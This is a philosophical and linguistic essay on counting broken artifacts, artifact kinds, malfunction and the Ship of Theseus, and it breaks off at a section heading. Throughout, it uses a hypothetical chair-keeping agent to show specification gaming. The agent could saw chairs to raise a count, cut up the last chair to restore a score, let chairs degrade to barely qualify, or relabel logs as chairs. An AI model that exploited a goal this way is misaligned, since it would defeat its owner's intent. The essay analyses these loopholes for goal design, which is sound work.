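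Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) proposed that the meaning of "fork" doesn't fully specify what counts as one, for adults or children. In their account, adults exclude a broken piece because they reason that a speaker who meant to include it would have said "piece of fork", an alternative young children don't readily think of. When one character described a divided shoe as "two shoes" and another as "two pieces of shoes", four-year-olds preferred the second description more often than chance, but three-year-olds did not. Children who had first practiced pointing to a "piece of sock" were also less likely to count pieces as wholes.

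Syrett and Aravind (2022) argued that adults differ less from children than this suggests. In their first experiment, 44 children aged three to six and 34 adults watched animals fetch things that a girl had asked for. They gave each animal a gold trophy for doing it, a blue ribbon for "kind of" doing it, or a black cross. Adults nearly always gave the ribbon to an animal that brought half a cup, while children were divided among all three awards. The older children gave fewer trophies if the girl had explained what she wanted the object for, such as drinking water.

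Their other two experiments tested only adults. In one, 32 students judged sentences such as "Both girls have a fork" when one girl's fork was incomplete. They accepted these sentences 65.7% of the time, compared with 100% when both objects were whole. Of the students, 72% accepted them at least nine times out of ten, so given that average, the rest must have almost always rejected them. In the other experiment, 56 students counted objects in pictures. They included partial spoons much more often when told just "Count the spoons" than when told "I am going to eat some soup. Count the spoons I can use."

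The speaker's purpose evidently changes how adults count, but it may not explain why children count differently. *The role of pragmatic context in children's quantification of parts and wholes*, a preprint reporting five experiments, found that mentioning the speaker's goal made both children and adults only somewhat less likely to count pieces, which left most of the difference between the two groups unexplained. The groups differed most when the matching pieces of an object were present together, and adults were then especially likely to think of each piece as a part.

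In another preprint, *When and why parts count*, some children denied that a piece of a fork was a fork but still counted it as one. Adults counted such a piece as ½ at most. The children's answers are a problem for every explanation that depends on what children are willing to call a fork. The preprint suggests that children understand that the piece adds something to the total but cannot yet work with fractions, so they can only add 1. This explains well why children counted pieces that they said were not forks, but not why they were also readier than adults to call a piece a fork, so there is probably more than one cause.

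The results from adults matter more for an agent in a workshop. Competent speakers disagree about whether half a spoon is a spoon, and most become stricter once they know what the spoon is for. An agent that has learned the word "chair" from ordinary speech would therefore not have learned a single rule for counting chairs.

### How many fences surround a yard?

Sawing a chair in half makes it unclear how many chairs there are, but the number of fences or twigs can be unclear even when nothing has been cut. "Chair" is quantized, meaning that no chair has another chair as a proper part. "Fence" and "twig" are not quantized, because a stretch of fence is a fence and most of a twig is also a twig. Sutton and Filip, in *Countability*, credit this observation to Zucchi and White, who used it in the 1990s against the theory that all count nouns are quantized. Zamparelli, in *Countability Shifts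 and Abstract Nouns*, gives "splinter" as another example.

Suppose a fence runs along all four sides of the workshop's yard. Someone could say that the yard has one fence, or four, one on each side. If context determines the units, as Rothstein proposes, both answers can be correct. The number is four if the units are the sides and one if the unit is the whole enclosure, though the total weight of the fence is the same in both cases.

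If an agent had to maintain four fences and could choose the context, it could raise its score from 0.25 to 1 by listing one fence as four in its inventory. A designer can prevent this by fixing the context in advance. One natural choice is to count each largest connected stretch as one fence, which resembles a condition that Scott Grimm has proposed for countable things in general. The agent could then no longer change the count by redescribing the yard, but it could still raise it by sawing, as it could with sticks, because cutting two gaps in a fence that surrounds the yard leaves two connected stretches.

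Objects that are used together raise the same problem. Sutton and Filip note that a teacup and its saucer can count as one item of kitchenware or two. A table, a stool and a mirror are three items of furniture, but together they can form a vanity, which is one item. A whisk and a teaspoon don't ordinarily count as a single item, since they have no joint use. So the number of items may depend on how people use the objects, even when every object has a clear boundary.

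### Who has more furniture?

Barner and Snedeker (2005) found that adults and four-year-olds compared amounts of furniture by the number of pieces, even though "furniture" is a mass noun like "water". In their test, one character had two large tables and two large chairs, and another had three small tables and three small chairs, which took up less space in total. Both age groups said that the character with six pieces had more furniture. They judged "toothpaste" by volume and "shoes" by number. For words that can be either mass or count, the judgment depended on the grammar, so people compared "strings" by number but "string" by overall quantity.

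A third possibility is that people compare furniture by how well it does its job. The linguist James McCawley suggested this in 1975 with an example. Fred has four chairs, three magazine racks, two coffee tables and a lamp. McCawley has two chairs, a desk, a bed, a sofa and a table. McCawley counted ten pieces for Fred and six for himself, but thought his six amounted to more furniture.

Grimm and Levin (2012), in *Who Has More Furniture?*, developed the idea into a theory. They argue that the meaning of an artifact noun includes an event the artifact is for. For a chair the event is sitting, and a person sits on one chair at a time, so "chair" is a count noun. For furniture the event is furnishing a space, which usually takes several different pieces, so "furniture" is a mass noun. The event need only be possible, because furniture stacked in a hallway is still furniture.

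They tested this theory in three experiments, with 20 participants for each item. In the first, all 20 said that a sofa, two chairs, a coffee table and a bookcase were more furniture than five chairs. Both sets have five pieces, so this shows only that people use something other than number to break a tie. The third experiment is more informative because the more varied set had fewer pieces. It compared a sofa, an easy chair, a coffee table and a small bookcase with a table and four chairs. When the pieces were in two friends' rooms, 65% of participants said the varied set was more furniture. When two dealers had bought the same pieces at an auction, only 25% did. The difference is only about eight people, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

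Le, Bale and Barner (2025), in a paper also called *Who Has More Furniture?*, ran a larger test with a clearer difference in number. One cartoon monster had ten pieces of the same kind, and another had five pieces, each of a different kind. A penguin said which monster had more, and 140 English speakers judged whether the penguin was right. For half of the participants, the penguin first mentioned a purpose, such as furnishing a new house.

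| Participants | Share of judgments that favored variety, no purpose given | Share that favored variety, purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers, mass and count nouns together | 14% | 22% |
| French speakers | 11% | 31% |

The English speakers favored variety in 18% of judgments, both for mass nouns such as "furniture" and for count nouns such as "tools". The effect of mentioning a purpose was too small to be statistically reliable among the English speakers alone. Le and colleagues then tested 140 French speakers, because the French word for furniture, *meubles*, is a count noun. In the combined data, mentioning a purpose made people favor variety more often, but their language made no difference.

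These results are hard to reconcile with the view that mass nouns like "furniture" are especially open to comparison by function. They do not rule out that function matters when the numbers are close. Grimm and Levin's sets differed by one piece, and Le and colleagues suggest that such a small difference may not have stood out.

Experiments about the word "more" are also limited in what they can reveal about goals. Someone might agree that ten identical chairs are more furniture than five different pieces, and still much prefer the five pieces for a new house. An agent told to get as much furniture as possible could reasonably go by the number of pieces, but it would then do best to buy the cheapest stools it could find, which would probably be a bad result for its owner.

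### What happens when an agent's score depends on the count

Different ways of counting a broken chair give an agent quite different reasons to act. This table applies three of them to the workshop, assuming a piece's fractional share is its share of a chair's weight.

| What happens | Separate pieces | Fractional shares | Whole chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Someone saws one chair in half | 5 | 4 | 3 |
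| Someone saws one chair in half and burns one half | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Someone saws all four chairs in half | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Three chairs burn, and someone saws the last into quarters | 4 | 1 | 0 |

If the score rises with the number of pieces, the agent does best by sawing up every chair it can find. Capping the score at four chairs removes the reason to go beyond four, but a cap isn't enough. In the last row, a fire has destroyed three chairs, and the agent could restore a perfect score by cutting up the only one left.

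Counting fractional shares removes that incentive, because sawing never raises the total. Ignoring sawdust, it never lowers the total either, so the agent would have no reason to prevent someone from sawing all four chairs in half. Since each chair weighs 5 kg, the number of chairs under this rule is the weight of the remaining chair wood divided by 5 kg. The designer has turned the owner's request for four chairs into a goal about an amount of wood. Ten loose legs weighing half a kilogram each would count as one chair.

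Only the count of whole chairs treats sawing as a loss, but it needs a standard of wholeness. A chair that has lost one screw is presumably whole, and half a chair is not. The designer has to draw a line somewhere between them, and the agent's score will drop only when a chair crosses it. Under a strict standard, a chair with a missing leg counts the same as a pile of ash, so once the leg comes off, the agent has no reason to keep the rest from burning. Under a loose standard, the agent can let all four chairs deteriorate until they barely qualify.

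A designer could soften the drop by giving partial credit for a damaged chair that is still in one piece, and none for loose pieces. That would protect the three-legged chair from the fire, but someone would have to decide how much each kind of damage matters. Weight is a poor guide, because losing a leg might remove only a tenth of the chair's weight and still make it useless for sitting.

Stating a purpose helps, as it did for the students who counted only the spoons they could use for soup. "Keep four chairs that people can sit on" is more precise than "keep four chairs". But taken literally, it gives the agent no credit for keeping a chair with a snapped leg that a carpenter could mend in an hour, even though most owners would want it kept.

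## What makes something a chair: its function, its form or its maker's intention?

Suppose one leg of a chair in the workshop has cracked. The chair still stands, but the leg would give way under anyone who sat down, and a carpenter could glue it in an hour. If the object still counts as a chair, the agent has the four chairs its goal requires, and otherwise it has only three.

The question is whether an object belongs to the kind "chair" at a given time. Answering it doesn't settle whether the object is the same chair that stood there last year. Koslicki and Massin (2025), in *Artifact-Functions*, also separate it from the question of what makes something an artifact at all. A joint that an apprentice cut for practice is an artifact, but it isn't a chair.

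### What it can do now

On the simplest functional account, a chair is anything that can now support a seated person. A designer could test this by putting a weight on the seat. The account also fits the way people explain artifacts to each other. Crelier and Parente (2013), in *Artifacts, Agents and Intentions*, point out that someone who asks what a knife is expects to hear what people use it for, not just a description of the blade and handle.

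But if a chair is anything people can sit on, too many things count as chairs. Ho (2022) observes in *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* that people can sit on tables, stones and boxes. Under this definition, an agent that had to keep four chairs could let them all burn and replace them with four crates. In the summary of a talk, Koslicki similarly notes that an anvil can hold a door open, but nobody concludes that anvils are a kind of doorstop.

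It also leaves out things most people would include. Koslicki's other example is a malfunctioning can-opener, which is still a can-opener and still has the function of opening cans, although it seems unable to open any. If only things that can hold a sitter are chairs, then a chair that breaks badly enough stops being a chair. It is then hard to say what is wrong with it, since a curtain can't hold a sitter either and isn't defective for that reason.

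Someone could accept that a broken chair is not a chair. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen describe two readings of "malfunctioning F", taken from the philosophers Jespersen and Carrara. Malfunctioning Fs are Fs on the first reading but not on the second, which treats "broken chair" like "counterfeit banknote". The second reading is coherent, but it implies that the workshop has three chairs until the glue on the broken one dries, and four afterwards.

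### What it is supposed to do

The usual solution is to define chairs by their proper function, which is what an artifact is supposed to do, whether or not it can do it now. Crelier and Parente distinguish this from a system function, which depends only on what the object can do in its present setting. For example, a chair that someone stands on to reach a high shelf has the system function of a ladder. If it becomes too wobbly to stand on but is still fine to sit on, it loses that function, but nobody would call it a broken chair. If it can no longer hold a sitter, it malfunctions because it can't perform its proper function.

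Philosophers disagree about where proper functions come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ruth Millikan the view that they come from a history of copying. People kept making chairs because earlier chairs were good to sit on, so a new chair is for sitting. A chair with a cracked leg has the same history, so it is still for sitting. The first example of a new invention has no such history, so Millikan allows it to get its function from its maker's intention.

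Lynne Rudder Baker relied on intentions throughout. In Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an artifact is a real object that consists of some materials but isn't identical to them, and its intended function determines what kind of thing it is. A clock is a clock because it is for telling time, whatever its parts are made of. Baker then defines a malfunction by two conditions:

1. The artifact fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
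2. The failure happens when a competent user tries to use the artifact for that function, in conditions it was designed for.

A perpetual motion machine fails the first condition, so it never malfunctions. A car that has run out of gas fails the second. A dining chair that collapses under a motorcycle has not malfunctioned either, because nobody designed it to hold one. Strictly speaking, the cracked chair does not malfunction until someone sits on it in the ordinary way.

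An artifact can malfunction without ceasing to exist. Baker imagines a hammer with a rubber head that someone uses on stone. The head falls apart, but the hammer still exists and still has its function, "perhaps never to be carried out again". By the same reasoning, the cracked chair is still a chair, and the agent meets its goal of four chairs. Like any loose standard, this one would let the agent meet its goal even if all four chairs had broken legs.

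At some point a broken chair must stop being a chair. Baker held that the space shuttle Columbia went out of existence when it broke up in 2003, although its particles did not. There is no sharp line between the ruined hammer and the lost shuttle, and Baker concluded that the vagueness is in the world and not only in our words. That may be true, but a designer still has to decide when a broken chair no longer counts as a chair.

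### What its maker intended

If intentions determine what an artifact is for, they might also directly determine what kind of thing it is, a view Amie Thomasson has developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thomasson holds that something belongs to an artifact kind only if it is the product of a "largely successful" intention to make a thing of that kind. The maker must have a substantive idea of what such things are like, one that largely matches the ideas of earlier makers, and must try to give the object the relevant features. These features need not be functional. Paper towels and sponges both wipe up spills, but people throw away the towel and rinse the sponge, and Thomasson thinks such norms are part of what distinguishes the two kinds.

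Failed and accidental products are a good test of this view. If a carpenter tries to make a chair but splits every piece of wood, the resulting heap of splinters isn't a chair, because the intention was not largely successful. An offcut that happens to have a flat top at seat height isn't a chair either, even though a person could sit on it, because nobody was trying to make one. Both results seem right, but the test of present capacity would wrongly count the offcut as a chair.

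Koslicki (2018) points out in *Artifacts*, though, that accidental products can change their status. If the workshop began selling copies of the offcut because customers liked it, the copies would be seats on Thomasson's view, but the original would not, even if nobody could tell them apart.

Koslicki raises two larger problems for theories that rely on makers' intentions, including Baker's. One is that users sometimes seem to overrule the maker. Suppose that Alexander Graham Bell had meant the telephone to be an aid for people with poor hearing. These theories would then imply that what Bell invented was a hearing aid, and that every later device made to be the same sort of thing is one too. Koslicki considers three replies:

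- Bell's intention was really more general, such as to turn sound into electronic signals. But this changes the example, which specified what Bell had in mind.
- Users added a second function to the original one. But then ordinary hearing aids would count as telephones.
- Users decide what kind of thing it is. This gives up the theory, offers no rule for when makers and users disagree, and leaves an invention that never finds a user without any kind.

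Similarly, if a carpenter made a low wooden stand for plants but three generations of a family have sat on it, the family will probably include it when they count their chairs.

The other problem is that these theories make it too easy to create new artifacts. Their defenders usually accept that a broken thing can still belong to its kind. Some also accept that a person can turn a found object into an artifact without changing it physically, as when someone decides that a piece of driftwood is a bench. Koslicki combines the two. If someone decides that a pen is a thermometer and does nothing to it, perhaps it is a thermometer that doesn't work. This is implausible. Defenders could say that the intention failed, but they would then have to explain which intentions succeed. This matters a good deal for an artificial agent with a goal about making chairs. If its own intentions counted, it could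 declare that four logs were defective chairs.

The cracked chair is an easy case for Thomasson. The carpenter succeeded in making a chair years ago, and a later crack can't change that, so the workshop has four chairs. If the leg had already been cracked when the carpenter finished, the answer would depend on how much success "largely" requires. But a condition about how a thing was made gives an agent little guidance about when later damage means it is no longer a chair.

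### What shape it has

On the views discussed so far, two objects with the same shape could belong to different kinds. Classifying objects would be much easier for an agent with a camera if shape alone determined their kind, since the agent can't see a maker's intention.

Chairs don't share a shape. Ho's example is the Balans chair, which has a sloping seat and a rest for the shins, so the sitter half kneels. Ho estimates that it is "perhaps 90% dissimilar" to a normal chair, yet people call it a chair and sit on it. Ho criticizes an earlier recognition system for relying, in effect, on a list of approved shapes, with one visual description for ordinary chairs and another for the Balans chair. Such a list doesn't capture what the two have in common, and it will fail when someone invents another design. Ho's 1987 program instead used a single functional definition to infer that both objects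 could serve as chairs.

Judging by shape can also count objects that don't work as chairs. A cardboard chair on a theater stage can look exactly like an oak one from the front row. Whether the agent counts the cracked chair depends on how visible the damage is. A hairline crack hardly changes the shape, so the agent would count four chairs. If the leg had come off, it would probably count three, although the chair is equally useless for sitting in both cases.

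Shape is still good evidence for an agent that has nothing else to go on, because most things that look like chairs are chairs. Some theories also define artifacts partly by shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Crawford Elder's view that many artifacts belong to "copied kinds", which combine a distinctive shape or make-up with a proper function and a usual place in relation to other things. For example, people copy floor lamps from household to household because lamps of that sort have worked well for lighting rooms. Elder thinks this makes artifact kinds as independent of our minds as biological ones. His theory has the odd consequence that neckties don't form a copied kind, because they don't seem to have a proper function.

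### Objects as matter with a form

Philosophers also use "form" in a sense that goes back to Aristotle and covers much more than shape. Hylomorphism is the view that an object is a compound of matter and form in this sense. A chair's matter is its wood, and its form is whatever makes that wood a chair and not a stack of planks. This seems a promising way to explain what the sawn chair in the earlier examples lost while all its wood remained.

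Koslicki defends a version of hylomorphism but finds artifacts hard to fit into it. The difficulty comes from three claims that are each plausible:

1. An object's form is intrinsic to it, so it doesn't depend on anything outside the object.
2. An object's form is closely connected to its essence, which is what the object fundamentally is.
3. An artifact is essentially the product of someone's successful intention to create it.

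A chair's maker is not part of the chair. If the maker's intention helps make something a chair, then part of the chair's essence lies outside it, and its form can hardly be wholly intrinsic.

An example from Baker shows why the third claim is tempting anyway. A cosmic ray strikes a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp and happens to turn it red with white letters. The result could look exactly like a stop sign, but Baker denies that it is one, because no one made it to direct traffic. If a flood piled driftwood into a perfect copy of one of the workshop's chairs, the same reasoning would imply that the copy was not a chair, even though the two differed only in their histories.

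Simon Evnine accepts this consequence. His theory resembles hylomorphism but gives traditional forms little role, and it makes the act of creation essential to an artifact. As Koslicki explains it, the carpenter could have made the very same chair from different wood, or a week later, but a different carpenter could not have made it. The chair's kind comes from the concept that guided the carpenter. Even a chair made purely for display has the function of being sat on, because that function comes with the kind. Evnine also holds that a broken member of a kind is still a member, so the workshop still has four chairs.

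Koslicki's position gives no such definite answer. The 2018 chapter concludes that no existing theory of artifacts is entirely satisfactory, and that inventors can be wrong about how best to use their inventions, which other people can discover by trying. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki goes further and argues for paying more attention to the objects themselves, because some sensible classifications conflict with both makers' intentions and users' practices. This approach would avoid classifying a broken thermometer as a pen. But it would also have to explain why a can-opener that can't open cans is a can-opener, since the most obvious fact about the object is that it doesn't work.

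Perhaps no single answer is correct. Guengoer (2023) argues for pluralism about artifact concepts because people's practices with artifacts are too varied for one account to fit. A furniture museum that counts the cracked chair and a restaurant that doesn't could then both be right. Pluralism is less of a problem for someone writing a goal than for a metaphysician, because the goal's writer usually knows what the chairs are for.

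### Dispositions, functions and roles

Researchers in formal ontology face a similar choice. They define categories precisely so that different computer systems can share data, and a database has to record something about a broken chair. *Basic Formal Ontology*, a widely used set of very general categories, distinguishes three relevant kinds of property. *Artifactual Functions* (Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki, 2024) summarizes the definitions, and the table applies them to a chair.

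| Category | What the property depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The object's physical makeup; it can't end unless the object changes physically | The chair would burn if someone lit it |
| Function | A disposition that the object has because of how it came to exist, such as through design | The chair would hold a person who sat down |
| Role | The object's circumstances; it can end without any physical change | The chair is holding a door open |

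These definitions distinguish sitting on a chair from propping a door open with it, but they make malfunction impossible. Toyoshima and Jansen explain why using Jansen's earlier definition, under which an object "has a malfunction" if it has a function but lacks the disposition to perform it. If the function is that disposition, an object can't have one without the other. When the leg cracks and the chair loses its disposition to hold a sitter, it also loses its function, so it doesn't count as malfunctioning.

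A car chained to a block of concrete still has the disposition to drive, because the chain has changed nothing inside it. Similarly, a chair with a heavy box on the seat can still hold a person once someone moves the box. But fuel that soaks a car's ignition plug changes the car physically, and a crack in a chair's leg changes the chair physically. In these cases, it doesn't help to say that the disposition is still there but blocked.

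Jansen's definition also fills a gap in Baker's. Jansen distinguishes having a malfunction from malfunctioning, which happens only when the object is in the relevant situation and fails to perform. The cracked chair has a malfunction even in an empty room, but it is malfunctioning only when it fails to hold someone who sits on it. An agent that looks after chairs needs the notion of having a malfunction, because it should call the carpenter before anyone sits down.

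Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2026), in *Toward a Realizable-Centered Approach to Artifacts in Applied Ontology*, define artifacts through dispositions in a broader sense, including those that depend on an object's surroundings. They distinguish two types of things people call artifacts. A "canonical artifact", such as a clay pot, is something a person produced for a purpose. A "usefact", such as a pebble that serves as a paperweight, is something a person intends to use for a purpose other than the one, if any, it was produced for.

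The formal difference between canonical artifacts and usefacts is whether the object gains a new disposition in more than name. When a potter shapes clay, it gains a disposition to hold liquid, and nothing it was disposed to do before would have counted as holding liquid. A pebble that someone picks up to hold down papers was already solid enough to do so. The intention gives it a new disposition in name, but whenever it holds down papers it also exercises the old one. The driftwood bench would presumably be a usefact for the same reason, and so would a chair that someone intends to stand on, although the chair would also remain a canonical artifact. This rule is clearer than those in the theories of makers' intentions, and it would stop an agent from turning a log into a canonical chair just by deciding to sit on it.

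Toyoshima and Jansen use this framework to define malfunctioning. Roughly, a canonical artifact is malfunctioning if someone intends to use it for the purpose it was produced for and it fails to perform that function. This works well for a pot that leaks or a chair that wobbles. It is less clear how the definition applies when the damage is complete, because the object must still have the function, and the function depends on a disposition that a chair with a useless leg may no longer have.

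They also deliberately define malfunctioning for individual objects, not for kinds. Whether a smartphone that can't make calls is still a smartphone depends, they say, on how one defines "smartphone". The agent could therefore use their account to record that one of the objects in the workshop is faulty, but not to decide whether to report three chairs or four. This is less serious than it sounds, because an owner who learns that there are four chairs and that one has a bad leg knows everything that matters, and a goal can weight the number of chairs and their condition separately.

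Amrei Bahr, whose work Toyoshima and Jansen discuss, offers the most useful suggestion for drawing the line. She says that a chair with a broken leg can keep a function it can't currently perform if people made it for that function or regularly use such things that way, and if there is good reason to think someone can fix it. Her example is the function of serving as a ladder, which she thinks chairs have because people so often stand on them. Toyoshima and Jansen suggest that being repairable might itself be a disposition to regain a lost disposition, which the cracked chair has and a pile of ash lacks.

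A rule based on Bahr's conditions would handle the workshop better than the simpler answers. It would count something as a chair if people made it for sitting or regularly sit on things like it, and if it can hold a person or could after a carpenter repaired it. The cracked chair and the Balans chair pass, and the ash and the cardboard prop fail. The agent meets its goal of four chairs and still has a fault to report. But the rule needs a limit on what counts as a repair, since a carpenter could build a new chair around one surviving leg.

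## Is a ship the same ship after all its planks have been replaced?

If a carpenter replaces every part of an heirloom chair over the years, the result is still a chair made for sitting, and people can still sit on it. It is less clear whether it is still the heirloom. Philosophers have argued about such cases since antiquity, usually with a ship as the example.

Plutarch tells the original story in *Life of Theseus*, 23. The hero Theseus sailed home to Athens in a ship with thirty oars, and the Athenians preserved it until the time of Demetrius Phalereus, who governed the city from 317 to 307 BC. From time to time they replaced old timbers with sound ones. Philosophers used the ship as an example when they argued about growth. Some held that it was still the same ship, and others denied it.

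Plutarch's story has only one ship at any moment, so neither answer leads to a contradiction. In *The Ship of Theseus*, a passage from his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), Hobbes made the problem harder by imagining that someone kept the old planks as they were removed and put them back together in the same order. This second ship has all the parts of the original, so it seems to be the original too. But then there would be "two ships numerically the same, which is absurd".

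*The Ship of Theseus*, an extract from Roderick Chisholm's book *Person and Object*, makes the puzzle practical. In Chisholm's version, the new planks are aluminum, and the captain has vowed to go down with his ship. The aluminum ship and the rebuilt wooden one collide and start to sink together, and the captain has to decide which to stay on.

An agent looking after the heirloom could face the same choice. Suppose the carpenter kept the old parts in a loft while renewing the chair, and later put them back together. The workshop now has five chairs: three plain ones, the renewed chair and the rebuilt chair. A fire threatens the last two, and the agent can carry out only one. Whichever it saves, the workshop will still have four chairs and 20 kg of wood, so an agent with a goal about an amount of wood or a kind of object can save either, while an agent with a goal about the heirloom has to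 know which of the two is the heirloom.

### An argument that ends in a contradiction

Five plausible claims about the ships can't all be true:

1. There was exactly one ship at the start (the original).
2. The repaired ship is the original.
3. The rebuilt ship is the original.
4. If x is identical to z, and y is identical to z, then x is identical to y.
5. The repaired ship and the rebuilt ship are two different ships.

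Claims 2, 3 and 4 together imply that the repaired ship is the rebuilt ship, which contradicts claim 5. Claim 1 ensures that "the original" means the same thing in claims 2 and 3.

Everyday practice supports claims 2 and 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) points out that if objects could not survive such changes, no soldier could keep a single rifle, and car body shops would be manufacturers. A more careful argument for claim 2 starts from the premise that replacing one plank surely doesn't destroy a ship. If the ship has 500 planks, it is the same ship after the first replacement as before it, the same after the second as after the first, and so on. Identity is transitive (if a is b and b is c, then a is c), so the ship after 500 replacements is the original.

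Claim 4 follows from Leibniz's Law. Suppose a is b and b is c, but a is not c. Then b has a property that a lacks, being identical to c, which is impossible if a and b are one thing. So identity is transitive. It is also symmetric, meaning that if a is b, then b is a, and transitivity and symmetry together give claim 4. The plank-by-plank argument for claim 2 also relies on transitivity, so anyone who drops transitivity to escape the contradiction loses that argument too.

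The main positions differ over which claim to give up.

| Position | Claim to give up |
|---|---|
| A ship can't survive the loss of its planks | 2 |
| A ship lasts as long as it has an unbroken history as a ship | 3 |
| Planks make up a ship but are not identical to it | 3 |
| The original is whichever later ship continues it best | 2, 3 or both, depending on the case |
| Two ships shared all their early history | 1 |
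| "Was the original" expresses a looser relation than identity | 4, for that relation |
| Things are the same only relative to a kind | 4, unless every "same" in it refers to one kind |
| There are no ships | 1 |

### Only the old planks will do

Hobbes thought the answer depends on what a thing's name stands for. "Water" stands for some matter, so the water in a cloud can be the same water that was once in the sea. A river stays the same river as long as it flows from the same source, whatever water is in it. He thought "ship" stands for matter in a certain shape, so a ship with no original planks is a different ship, and one with some of them is "partly the same, and partly not the same".

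This would give an agent a convenient scale. If the heirloom contained 4 kg of its original wood and 1 kg of new wood, the agent could score it at 0.8. But numerical identity, as philosophers usually understand it, doesn't come in degrees. Hobbes also gives little argument that a ship is more like a shaped piece of matter than like a city, which he thought could stay the same while all its citizens changed.

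Chisholm defended a much stricter principle, mereological essentialism. Plantinga's *On Mereological Essentialism* quotes him as holding that if something has a certain part, it has that part in every possible world in which it exists. On this view, a chair with a particular brass screw could not have existed without that screw. *Mereological Essentialism Restricted* explains that by "part" Chisholm meant something that can exist separately, such as a petal of a rose, and not the rose's color or the arrangement of its petals.

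Chisholm distinguished strict identity, which requires exactly the same parts, from identity in a "loose and popular" sense. What people call one ship over many years is, strictly, a series of different objects, each of which stands in for the ship for a while. The repaired ship is the original only in the loose sense, but Chisholm didn't conclude that ordinary talk about repaired ships is a mistake. The rebuilt ship has the right parts to be the original strictly, but the original matter would have to keep existing while the planks lay scattered, or else stop existing and start again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm changed his mind about this over the years.

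In the strict sense, almost nothing lasts. Anyone who sits on the heirloom wears away a little of its wood, so an agent required to preserve it in this sense would have to keep everyone off it, and would probably fail anyway. The loose sense is more useful, but it isn't clear what makes a series of objects count as one ship. Chisholm relied on ordinary concepts such as "ship" to pick out the right series, and if the series are only ways of talking, there could be endless others that nobody has a word for.

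Moreland (2023), in *Why Mereological Essentialism Applies to Mereological Aggregates*, argues that mereological essentialism holds for ordinary-sized objects if nothing exists beyond what physics and chemistry describe. On that assumption, a chair is just an aggregate of smaller things, and a different set of smaller things is a different aggregate. But someone who finds it obvious that a chair can lose a screw and remain the same chair could just as well doubt that chairs are aggregates.

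A better argument against claim 2 draws on Saul Kripke's argument that a table made from one piece of wood could not have been made from a completely different piece. The shipbuilders could have made the original from its actual planks and, at the same time, built a second ship from the planks that in reality went into the repairs. Those would have been two ships, and two distinct things could not have been one thing. So if the second ship in this imaginary case is the repaired ship, the repaired ship isn't the original in reality either.

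The weak point is the assumption that the second ship would have been the repaired ship, since the two have quite different histories. Kripke said that his argument was irrelevant to what an object can change into, though the encyclopedia criticizes him for giving no reason. The argument also conflicts with the plank-by-plank reasoning, because it implies that replacing one particular plank ended the original ship, which is hard to believe.

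### An unbroken history as a ship

David Wiggins held that the repaired ship has a better claim to be the original than a ship rebuilt from the old planks. He thought that tracing an object through time requires a sortal, a concept that specifies what a thing is and therefore how to count and trace things of that kind. "Ship" is a sortal and "red" is not, because nobody can count the red things in a harbor without first deciding whether a red ship's red mast is a separate thing. The repaired ship can be traced as a ship at every moment from the day it was built to the present, whereas the old planks spent years in a pile.

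Some sortals apply to a thing for only part of its existence. Philosophers call these phase sortals. "Child" is one, because a child can grow up without ceasing to exist. A concept that applies to a thing for as long as it exists is called a substance sortal. "Heirloom" is presumably a phase sortal, since the chair existed before anyone inherited it and would still exist if the owner sold it to a stranger. An agent told to keep "the heirloom" therefore has to trace the object as something else, such as a chair.

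Wiggins's position fits the way people treat things in regular use. But it is unclear why an unbroken history should matter more than having the original parts, since people also accept that a rifle survives being taken apart for a thorough cleaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on relative identity describes a case where continuity leads to a bad result. It uses two sandals, each with a strap and a sole, but two of the workshop's chairs work as well. Suppose the heirloom stands by the window and an identical plain chair stands by the door. Each has a seat, a back and a base, and the carpenter swaps these parts between the chairs one at a time.

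| Exchange | Chair by the window | Chair by the door |
|---|---|---|
| None | Heirloom seat, back and base | Plain seat, back and base |
| Seats | Plain seat; heirloom back and base | Heirloom seat; plain back and base |
| Backs | Plain seat and back; heirloom base | Heirloom seat and back; plain base |
| Bases | Plain seat, back and base | Heirloom seat, back and base |

Suppose a carpenter takes a grandparent's chair that stands by the window and swaps its parts, one at a time, with those of another chair by the door. If a chair survives the replacement of one part, the heirloom is still by the window at the end, although everything the grandparent touched is now by the door. It seems much more natural to say that the carpenter took both chairs apart and rebuilt each on the other side of the room. An agent that tracked the heirloom by continuity would give itself a perfect score for guarding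 the chair by the window, even if the chair by the door burned.

Replacing less than a third of a chair at a time would lead to the same result more slowly, so the problem isn't that too much is replaced at once. This example seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that continuity is enough, because both chairs have unbroken histories, but following those histories leads to the wrong objects.

### The ship and its planks

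Baker holds that planks constitute a ship, as gold constitutes a ring, but are not identical to it, and that different planks can constitute it at different times. The repaired ship is the original, now made of new planks. The ship rebuilt from the old planks is a different ship, even though those planks once constituted the original. So Baker, like Wiggins, would give up claim 3.

This explains how the original planks can survive without the original ship, but it explains less well why the original ship couldn't come back when someone puts its planks together again. The intended function can't determine which ship is the original, since both are for sailing. Something else has to connect the original to one of them. An unbroken history is the obvious candidate, but it brings back the problem of the exchanged chairs.

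Critics also object to the idea that two objects can be in the same place at once. If someone throws a clay statue through a window, both the statue and the clay break the glass, which seems to give the break more causes than it needs. And since the statue and the clay consist of the same atoms in the same arrangement, it is hard to see why squashing would destroy the statue but not the clay. Catherine Sutton's answer is that they stand in different relations to people's intentions. That is plausible for a chair, since someone made it to sit on, while its wood would be wood whatever anyone intended.

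A designer who records objects in a database has to choose between similar views. Toyoshima, Barton and colleagues, in *The interconnection between artifacts and realizable entities*, describe three accounts of what happens when a potter shapes some clay:

- The clay continues to exist and becomes a pot.
- The clay ceases to exist, and a pot replaces it.
- The clay continues to exist, and a separate pot, which it constitutes, comes into existence.

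They adopt the first account for their system but say it could be adapted to the others. If making a chair only gives some wood a new property, it is natural to trace the heirloom by its wood, which leads to the rebuilt chair. The third account allows the chair to be traced separately from its wood. A database designer's choice of account could therefore affect which chair the agent saves, even if the designer never considered the puzzle about the ship.

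### The best continuer

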